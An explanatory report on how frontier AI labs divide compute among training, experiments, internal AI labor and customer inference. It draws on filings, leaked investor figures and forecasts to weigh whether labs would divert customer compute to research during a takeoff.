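# How a frontier AI lab divides its compute among training, experiments, internal AI labor and customer inference

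## The four uses of a lab's compute and how they are measured

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most advanced AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the labs within Google and Meta, which are much larger businesses. These labs depend on compute, the capacity of AI chips to do calculations. The same chip can help train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), a Tom's Hardware article on the company's S-1. An S-1 is the document an American company files with the securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

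How a lab divides this stock affects its finances, because customers bring in the revenue. It also affects the pace of AI progress, because most of the remaining compute goes into making better models. The division would matter most in a takeoff, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research enough to sharply accelerate progress. Better models would do more of the research, which would produce still better models, and this work would use the same chips that serve customers. A lab might then choose diversion, which means moving compute from customers to its own research and development (R&D).

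### Four uses

- A final training run produces a released model. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, and post-training, which turns the result into a usable assistant. The run behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an example.
- Experiments are all other research computing: trial runs, the generation of synthetic data, and models that the lab never releases. A team that trains a small model in two different ways, to see which method deserves a large run, is doing an experiment.
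- Internal AI labor is compute spent running the lab's own models as workers on its research and engineering. An example is a Claude agent (a model that carries out tasks of many steps with software tools) that writes code for Anthropic's training systems.
- Customer inference, or serving, is compute spent running finished models for paying and free users. Inference means running a trained model to get an output, as when someone asks ChatGPT to explain a tax form.

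R&D compute consists of final training runs, experiments and internal AI labor. Final training runs can be a small part of it, though many discussions of AI costs mention only them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final training runs for each company's released models. Because a lab pays for a model months before its release, they compared this cost with R&D compute spending over a period shifted one quarter earlier than the releases. Final training runs came to 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They calculated the rest by subtraction, so it combines experiments with any internal AI labor and doesn't show how much went to each.

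### Where the uses overlap

The four uses differ in purpose, but the calculations on the chip are often the same. In reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, a model attempts a task such as a programming problem many times. A grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Every attempt is inference, the same operation as answering a customer, and the attempts make up most of the data the model learns from. All of that inference counts as part of the final training run if the lab releases the model, and as an experiment if the lab shelves it.

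Synthetic data is also hard to classify. A lab has an existing model write text or solve problems and then trains a newer model on the output, so the compute runs inference for the sake of research. It belongs with experiments, but it is hard to separate from internal AI labor. Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to run experiments and to generate and process training data, according to the company's amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). When an agent decides what data a new model needs and then writes the data, the deciding counts as internal AI labor and the writing as an experiment, although one model may do both in a single session.

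When a lab's engineer and a paying customer give a coding agent the same bug, both requests set off the same computation, but the customer's counts as customer inference and the engineer's as internal AI labor, which the lab books as research. Rai notes that Anthropic's sales and operations teams also use Claude. Their use is neither research nor service to a customer. Outsiders can't sort such requests by monitoring the chips, and a lab can do so only if it records who made each request and why.

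### Dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

Analysts measure compute in three units. Dollars are what the lab pays for the chips. A chip-hour is one chip at the lab's disposal for one hour, busy or idle. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, are the individual sums and multiplications that a job requires. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by way of chip-hours:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3600) × price per chip-hour

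The peak is the chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves on the model's own arithmetic. The chip loses the rest while it waits for data from memory or other chips, or sits idle. The 3600 converts seconds into hours.

An H100, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard of comparison, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30% utilization, it completes about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore need 46.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 21,700 chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $94 million. At 10% utilization, it would need 140 million chip-hours and cost $281 million.

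This is why a share of spending is not a share of FLOP. Suppose that a lab does one final training run of this size at 30% utilization and, in the same period, experiments that add up to the same number of FLOP at 10%:

| | Final training run | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilization | 30% | 10% |
| Chip-hours | 46.8 million | 140.4 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $94 million | $281 million |
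| Share of FLOP | 50% | 50% |
| Share of spending | 25% | 75% |

Denain and Wu think that at real labs, the final training run's share of spending probably understates its share of FLOP. Experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, while engineers take care to keep the chips busy during a final run. Reinforcement learning narrows the gap because it adds a lot of inference to the final run, and inference uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. The size of that efficiency difference is uncertain. The main text of their article assumes a utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, while the appendix assumes 1–10%.

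Their other assumptions also make the estimates uncertain. For pre-training, they assume a utilization of 15–35% and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, which puts the cost of the example run between $60 million and $281 million. A single model can also greatly change a company's results. They estimate that MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models reduces the share of MiniMax's R&D compute used for final training runs from 22.6% to about 12%, which they regard as a lower bound.

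Labs own or rent many kinds of chip, so a count of chips means little without a common unit. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI companies' resources, uses the H100-equivalent. This unit compares each chip's peak speed with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. One of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100, and one of Nvidia's newer GB200s counts as 2.53. The H100 peak used here is twice the one in the cost formula because it is for 8-bit numbers, which a chip processes faster than the 16-bit numbers used in most of the training runs in Denain and Wu's sample. Using the 8-bit peak in the formula with a utilization for 16-bit work would mistakenly halve the cost.

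Dividing a lab's annual compute spending by the yearly cost of one H100-equivalent gives an estimate of its whole fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour, one H100-equivalent costs about $17,000 a year (8,760 hours), so that spending corresponds to about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000.

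Spending and power capacity can give very different estimates of how two labs' compute compares. According to press reports, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and OpenAI spent $16.3 billion, so Anthropic spent 42% as much. But in a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's data centers at 1.4 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of that year and its own at 1.9 gigawatts, which makes Anthropic's capacity about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity too late in the year to raise its annual spending much, or it may pay less for the Google and Amazon chips it uses. The two figures may also rest on different accounting, and the memo is OpenAI's estimate of a rival's capacity. For OpenAI itself, the two methods agree well at the end of 2025, when its power capacity implies 1.74 million H100-equivalents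 and its spending implies 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending is about a third higher than the estimate from power.

Chip-hours are the most direct measure of diversion, because a lab reassigns chips for a length of time. FLOP help estimate how much research the reassigned chips support, and dollars help estimate what the lab gives up.

### What company accounts record

A company's accounts sort compute by its commercial purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's compute appears under three headings. Cost of revenue is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. R&D expense covers training, research and internal use. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) describes the third heading, sales and marketing, as largely the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies for reselling Claude, plus its advertising.

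Free users are customers in the ordinary sense, but they produce no revenue, so the cost of serving them falls outside cost of revenue. Cost of revenue therefore understates customer inference by the amount free users consume. Tom's Hardware estimates the cost of free access at no more than $640 million in the first half of 2026, about 7% of Anthropic's compute bill. This cost most naturally belongs in sales and marketing, as a cost of winning future subscribers, but that line can't be used to measure it because the resellers' fees there are much larger than the compute costs.

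R&D expense includes researchers' pay as well as compute, but MiniMax and Z.ai published enough detail to separate the two. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year. R&D thus made up 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's figure covers fees paid to outside compute providers but excludes its own hardware.

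When a lab hasn't published accounts, analysts often estimate its inference spending from its gross margin, the fraction of revenue that remains after cost of revenue. Epoch AI did this for Anthropic in 2025, using revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported margin of 40% to estimate that inference cost $2.7 billion. The method depends on the leaked margin being accurate, and it assumes that cost of revenue is all compute.

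Gross margin also depends on where a company books the cost of training. Anthropic treats model development as R&D, as software companies usually do, but its models become outdated much faster than ordinary software. *Anthropic's S-1*, a finance newsletter's reading of the filing, reports that models less than about six months old brought in over 80% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (OnlyCFO, 2026). OnlyCFO calculates that gross margin for the first half of the year would be about 55.5% if half of R&D expense counted as a cost of revenue, compared with the 85% that Tom's Hardware gives under Anthropic's own method. OnlyCFO chose one-half arbitrarily, to show how sensitive the margin is. This also matters for diversion, because a lab that must keep training new models to keep its customers cannot treat all of its R&D compute as optional.

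Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to the labs' models from their own data centers. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales, books all the revenue and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and says this choice may change its estimates of their compute by 10–25%. It adds that a lab may not control how these chips are used, in which case it could not reassign them to research even if they appear in its accounts.

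The dollar value of internal AI labor depends on the price used. Anthropic values its own use of Claude at the rates it charges customers, and it reports that by this measure the monthly total passed its payroll, excluding stock compensation, in April 2026. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, objects that this value is notional, since Anthropic does not pay itself retail prices, and that it does not show what the usage costs. At a gross margin near 85%, the compute behind a dollar of list-price usage would cost a small fraction of a dollar.

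### The average share and the next chip

A lab that uses 30% of its compute to serve customers may give them a larger or smaller share of each new delivery. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, with 70,000 for R&D and 30,000 for customers, and receives 10,000 more when customers want more than it can serve. It may use all 10,000 to serve them, which raises their share of the fleet to 36%. The next delivery might go entirely to a training run. The average share reflects all these past decisions, some of which the lab made under quite different conditions.

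A large share also doesn't show that a lab would gain much by giving that use more chips. To get the most from its chips, a lab would move them between research and serving customers until one more chip was worth the same in either use. That could happen with 30% of the chips serving customers or with 70%. The lab would lose little by moving the first few chips away from customers if those chips were serving free users or sitting idle at night, but moving the last few would mean turning away the customers who pay most.

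The cost of an additional chip also varies. Labs order most of their capacity a year or more ahead and pay for it regardless of customer demand. When demand exceeds these orders, they rent more capacity for short periods at higher prices. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above the cost of its multiyear contracts, and that the company named this capacity as a main reason for its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The average price per chip-hour for that quarter would understate the cost of an additional chip.

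Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, a commentary on leaked OpenAI accounts, separates the cost of serving one more customer from the cost of training, which is largely fixed regardless of the number of customers. A lab can lose money overall and still make money on each customer it adds. If it stops using a chip to serve those customers but cannot cancel the contract for the chip, it keeps paying for the chip and loses all the revenue the chip was earning.

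## Three views of what a lab would do with its customer compute in a takeoff

Whether a lab in a takeoff would accept such a loss depends on how useful the chip would be for its research instead. Some forecasters expect automated research to become so valuable that labs give customers a shrinking share of their chips. Others expect labs to keep selling, because sales pay for the next chips and because most of the useful work AI could do is outside research. The decision may also change little, since R&D may already use most of the compute.

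### Turning inward

The most detailed forecast of a lab shifting compute from customers to internal work comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how the leading AI company would divide its chips. The estimate starts from public information about OpenAI in 2024 and assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI would still lead in 2027.

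| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average fleet (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

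Dean's summary gives looser figures for the end of 2027: 5–10% of compute for running AI researchers, 35% for their experiments, 20% for synthetic data, and 20% for training runs and external deployment (serving customers). The detailed forecast gives 20% to training runs and 13% to customers, or 33% together, so the last 20% in the summary is not a combined total.

The shift happens mainly because Dean expects experiments to become the bottleneck. Once AI systems can do research, the company has plenty of researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. Compute for experiments therefore grows steeply, while the share for running the AI researchers stays at 6%, because running more of them would take chips from the experiments. Even 6% would run about 600,000 copies of a model in late 2027, each producing 430 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Training runs lose share because Dean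 expects no large pre-training run in 2027. The company would instead keep post-training the large model it trained in 2026, which takes a lot of synthetic data. Customers lose share partly because the company delays releasing models that greatly speed up its own research.

Customers lose hardly any chips in this forecast, however. Multiplying their share by the size of the fleet gives them about 80,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2 million in late 2027. The number falls only in the final quarter, from a peak of about 2.2 million. Until then, the company shifts toward internal use by giving research most of its new chips. Dean also projects revenue of $140 billion in 2027 and compute costs of $100 billion, so even this company depends on sales.

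Dean calls the division among uses "a best guess not an informed forecast". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which projects how many large models developers will train, treats the fall in training's share to 20% as an aggressive scenario and uses 30% in its baseline. Total spending has roughly kept up with Dean's projection of $30 billion for the leading company in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This is evidence for the projected size of the fleet, but not for how the company would divide it.

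The argument that research could become worth more than sales starts from the number of researchers a lab could run. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the biggest innovations in AI may come from only "double digits" of top human researchers. A lab with AI systems of that quality could run thousands or millions of copies. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this could set off a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, but it also improves the AI systems used to find it. If they are right, the gains from moving a chip to research early would compound, whereas a chip that serves customers earns revenue only once for each hour of use.

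Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect that a takeoff driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. A lab that believed this might also give up a great deal of revenue for strategic reasons, either to reach such a takeoff first or to stop a rival from doing so.

Many researchers find it plausible that labs would turn inward. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research, ten expected labs to keep these models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. The most common reason for keeping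 a model internal, which came up in twelve interviews, was that selling it would also speed up competitors. Limited compute came up in ten. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

One interviewee, a former researcher at a frontier lab, suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salary. Spending the same $100,000 on serving customers would bring in about $670,000 at the 85% gross margin in Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, so research has less of an advantage than it seems. The $1 million figure is also based on the salary of a scarce human expert, and the hundred-thousandth copy of an AI researcher would probably add much less than the first.

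A lab could also keep a model internal without diverting customer compute to research. Another interviewee in the study expected labs to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it (distilled models). Customers could then use as many chips as before. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a narrow lead might do best to keep its strongest models and build products that competitors can't match. It concedes that this would probably destroy the lab's revenue from selling direct access to models, and it quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejecting the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands." *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, an essay by a former trader on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case for financial trading, where an advantage is worth most to a firm that keeps it to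 itself. Using models for products or trading could take compute away from the customers who now pay for access without giving any of it to research.

If a lab moved compute from customers to internal work, the shift would show up in its records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that labs track their compute by use and compare internal inference with external deployment. If both grow together, the company may simply be growing, but if internal inference grows much faster, AI systems are probably doing more of the research.

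### Continuing to sell

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the economic case against a focus on research in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect most AI systems to earn their revenue from ordinary work. They first cite historical evidence that US output per hour of labor grew by 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that growth, and they estimate that public R&D contributed about as much again, so R&D accounts for about a fifth of the total. Investment in machines and buildings accounts for around half, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how.

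One percent more labor raises US output by about 0.6%, which they think is about five times the effect of one percent more R&D. A company that pays for research also captures only a small part of the value, which weakens its incentive to use AI for research.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that by the time an AI system can do the whole of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs as well. Besides reasoning, researchers run long projects, work with colleagues, use complicated software and often handle equipment. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. A lab that could automate its own research would therefore also face enormous demand from customers.

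Erdil and Barnett treat AI research as a special case, because AI systems that improve AI could in principle speed up their own progress without new chips. If research needed only researchers, they would consider this about as likely as not. But research also needs experiments, so the outcome depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can replace another more easily. It is about 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett say that at that value, the acceleration would die out before AI software became ten times as efficient. They knew of no good estimate for AI research.

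This bottleneck does not clearly favor selling compute to customers. It makes the chips that serve them less valuable for running more AI researchers but more valuable for experiments, where Dean forecasts most of the additional research compute will go.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) later tried to make the missing estimate using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, researchers can readily replace compute, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. But if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, compute may remain a bottleneck. The sample is small, and the paper acknowledges that its data on research compute and wages are limited.

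*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might be automated before other office work. The first AI workers may be expensive to run and therefore scarce, so companies would use them to do highly paid work such as AI research. Mistakes also matter less in research, because a few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones. Few regulations require humans to do the research, and labs understand the work and own records of it they can train on. The response adds that rivalry between countries would favor research on AI, chips and weapons even if broad automation added more to economic growth.

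In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one commenter objected that money spent on automating a single narrow task could instead help create 100,000 artificial researchers, who would automate 100,000 tasks. In reply to other critics, one of the essay's authors narrowed the thesis to the claim that automating R&D alone would raise economic output significantly less than automating labor in general.

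That thesis could be true without settling what a lab would do, because the lab's choice depends on what the next chip is worth in each use, not on each activity's total value to the economy. The most relevant reply is the argument about scarce, expensive AI workers, because it concerns the best use of limited compute.

A more direct reason to keep selling is the need for money, which came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues. A startup founder told them that "holding a model back is expensive" and that labs must show investors growing revenue in order to raise another $20 billion every year. Competitors that kept selling would also gain the customers the lab gave up.

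Revenue matters less if automated research can sustain its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. They call the calculation rough and think the figure has been rising. Until it reaches 15%, lasting acceleration also needs growth in other inputs, such as compute. Their wider model includes a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and that output pays for more chips. A lab that stopped selling to customers would weaken its part in that loop.

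Anthropic seems to want both loops. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion, so it could not pay for those commitments without much more revenue or investment.

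A lab could also shift some compute from R&D to customers. A commenter on *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* argues that a lab short of money could do this within weeks to months and become profitable, if there were enough demand. If investors lost confidence during a takeoff, a lab might have to do this just when its research was becoming more productive.

### R&D already has most of the compute

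The view that diversion would change little is an inference from company accounts, not the position of a named advocate. If customers use a share *s* of a lab's compute and R&D uses the rest, moving a fraction *f* of the customers' chips multiplies R&D compute by

1 + *f* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

| Customers' share | R&D compute if half their chips move | R&D compute if all their chips move |
|---|---|---|
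| 13% | 1.07 times | 1.15 times |
| 30% | 1.21 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.50 times | 2.00 times |
| 70% | 2.17 times | 3.33 times |

Based on their accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai both belong near the top of this table. By moving every chip from customers to R&D, MiniMax would have gained about 27% more R&D compute in 2025 and Z.ai about 5%. A lab with 30% of its compute serving customers would gain 43%. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a lab's total compute would grow by 43% in about three and a half months, so it could get the same increase in R&D compute by waiting for new chips, without losing its customers.

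Some models of takeoff don't involve diverting customer compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds the compute for experiments constant and attributes all progress to better software. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab at "full speed" keeps its usual allocation of compute. Neither paper tests the effect of changing the split, so these assumptions don't show that diversion would be unimportant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves the allocation of compute among uses to future research.

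This argument treats R&D as one pool, but a lab could give all the diverted chips to one use. In Dean's figures for 2026, customers have 28% of the compute and AI researchers have 4%. Moving half of the customers' chips to R&D would increase total R&D compute by only about a fifth, but if all of them went to AI researchers, the lab could run four and a half times as many. The chips would suit that use because they already run inference, which is what AI researchers need.

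The other weakness is that if a takeoff lasted only a few months, chips ordered at the start might arrive after the takeoff ended, and the chips serving customers would be the lab's largest quick source of additional research compute. A gain equal to three and a half months of normal growth could then determine which lab finished first.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

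1. How large is customer inference? If it takes 13% of a lab's compute, diversion can add little to R&D as a whole. If it takes half or more, diversion could at least double R&D compute. The answer may differ between labs and change quickly as sales grow.

2. How much of it can the lab move? Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, says in ChinaTalk that labs have an "ongoing internal competition for compute resources", and he wonders whether they run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader of the interview replied that research and inference compute at top labs do not trade off so elastically.

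3. What research does it buy? More AI researchers may soon run out of chips for their experiments, while more experiments may need better ideas to test. The gain depends on which of these is scarce and on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models.

4. What does it cost? The lab gives up revenue immediately and may lose customers for good. The larger risk is to its funding, since investors would have to pay for chips that no longer earn anything. They might do so if they believed that the research would soon produce something far more valuable.

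## OpenAI's split, from leaked investor figures

Before Anthropic published its accounts, the public knew more about OpenAI's finances than about any other frontier lab's, mostly through leaks. The leaked figures suggest that R&D took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. OpenAI has disclosed a total budget for 2026, and some early projections for that year have leaked, but the actual split of its compute is not public.

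OpenAI's application for a stock-market listing has not filled the gap. The company filed it confidentially in June 2026, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to go public in 2027.

### Rebuilding the 2024 figures

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors financial documents that journalists also saw. According to reports in The Information and The New York Times, the company would spend $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It would also record $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years", which means that each year's accounts show only part of what the company spent.

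Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years, so the $1 billion in the accounts represented $2 billion of spending. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of R&D compute, or 74% of the $6.8 billion total. Epoch AI combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

The two-year amortization period is a guess. It is unclear what OpenAI was amortizing, since it rented nearly all its chips in 2024. If the $1 billion was the whole cost of research compute, R&D's share falls to 69%. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the share rises to 80%.

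Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion paid for final training runs. It counted the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025, to allow for the lag between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP. Satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate suggested a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run probably started in May 2024 and ended in September, so Epoch AI assumed a length of 90 to 165 days. It set the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values near the middle of these ranges, the cost is

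63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $370 million

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars with the cost formula. The table below simplifies the calculation, using $2 per chip-hour throughout and 30% utilization for the models priced from FLOP. The middle column shows the geometric mean of each range.

| Final training run | Epoch AI's range | Low | Middle | High |
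|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | $173 million | $370 million | $792 million |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $19 million | $42 million | $94 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10²⁴–10²⁶ FLOP | $2 million | $19 million | $187 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴–10²⁵ FLOP | $2 million | $6 million | $19 million |
| Other models, mostly GPT-4o updates | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | under $1 million | $4 million | $42 million |
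| Reasoning models (o1, o3 and variants) | 1–30% of their base models' compute | under $1 million | $3 million | $14 million |

The middle column adds up to $444 million. Epoch AI used the full ranges and estimated roughly $500 million, about a tenth of R&D compute. The other $4.5 billion went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D work.

GPT-4.5 accounts for more than 80% of the total in the middle column, so the result depends mainly on one model whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. But even if GPT-4.5 had cost $1.19 billion (100,000 chips running for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour), all the final training runs together would have taken only about a quarter of R&D compute.

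OpenAI uses the word "training" broadly. The $3 billion under that heading is about six times Epoch AI's estimate for the final training runs, so most of it must have paid for something else. The compute forecast for *AI 2027* assigned 40% of the leading company's 2024 compute to training runs. By Epoch AI's figures, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total, so the 40% either includes many runs that never produced a released model or is much too high.

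### Weak points in the estimate

Epoch AI warns that the investor figures are not completely reliable, partly because they include a projection for the last quarter of 2024, but it finds them plausible. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly made a large loss, which is consistent with compute spending of $6 billion or more. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would also give it a believable gross margin of about 50%.

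Later leaks suggest that inference cost more. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent $2.4 billion on inference and hosting in 2024. That would reduce R&D's share from 74% to 68%. TechSpot, reporting on leaked accounts, puts OpenAI's cost of revenue that year at $2.65 billion. If all of that was inference, R&D's share was 65%.

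The $5 billion for R&D may also be too high. Sevilla and colleagues estimate R&D compute at $8.3 billion in 2025 and say it grew about 2.3-fold from 2024. Growth from $5 billion would have been only 1.7-fold. A 2.3-fold increase implies about $3.6 billion in 2024, which is closer to the total without Epoch AI's adjustment for amortization. With inference at $2.4 billion, R&D's share would then be 60%.

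The estimate also omits the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant and the Azure cloud service. Epoch AI's high estimate for this compute is about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding it to the 2024 figures would raise the customers' share from 26% to 41%. However, OpenAI probably couldn't have moved those chips to research, because Microsoft runs them. OpenAI also hasn't received a share of the revenue from them since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. The 26% figure is therefore the better guide to how much compute OpenAI could divert to research.

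None of these corrections changes the main result that R&D used more compute than customers did in 2024. But they suggest that 74% is in the upper part of the plausible range.

### MiniMax and Z.ai as a comparison

Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai to see whether OpenAI's small share of R&D compute spending on final training runs was unusual. They estimated the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much on R&D compute as either Chinese company, and their businesses differ, yet the share was low at all three, so a low share is probably not peculiar to OpenAI.

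The Chinese companies' R&D spending comes from stock-exchange documents, which are better evidence than leaked projections, but the cost of their final training runs is still an estimate. Denain and Wu measured the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In each of 50,000 repetitions, they drew one price and one utilization for each kind of training and applied them to all the models, reasoning that both depend more on the market and the period than on the individual model. If the true price is higher than they assume, every model costs more than estimated, so the errors don't cancel out.

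The error bars are wide. With the Hailuo video models excluded, MiniMax's share has a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes the central estimates for all three companies. Z.ai's share may look somewhat too high because its R&D spending figure leaves out the hardware it owns, but the effect is probably small, since the company seems to do most of its training on rented chips.

Denain and Wu consider whether the differences arise because some companies are catching up with the frontier. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas that turn out not to work. A company further behind can learn from publications and rumors, study a rival's model, or train on that model's answers. Knowing that something is possible also helps. The company that is behind should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger part of its R&D compute on final runs.

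MiniMax fits this explanation. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, a larger number than it alleged for DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, a hint that Z.ai trained it on a rival's output, but the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on Hailuo, which brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

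### A roughly even split in 2025

OpenAI's compute spending more than doubled in 2025, and most of the increase went to serving customers. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the company spent $8.3 billion on R&D compute and over $8 billion on inference that year. Press reports put its total cloud bill at $16.3 billion, which is consistent with these estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) likewise describes the 2025 split as roughly even.

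The inference figure comes from reporting by The Information, which put the cost of serving paying users at about $4.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues infer that free users cost about $4 billion. They also calculate total inference from the company's revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%:

$13.1 billion × (1 − 0.33) ≈ $8.8 billion

They published their article in January 2026 and raised the inference estimate in March, after receiving new information. Another part of the article still gives inference's share of compute as 40%, which may be left over from the earlier version.

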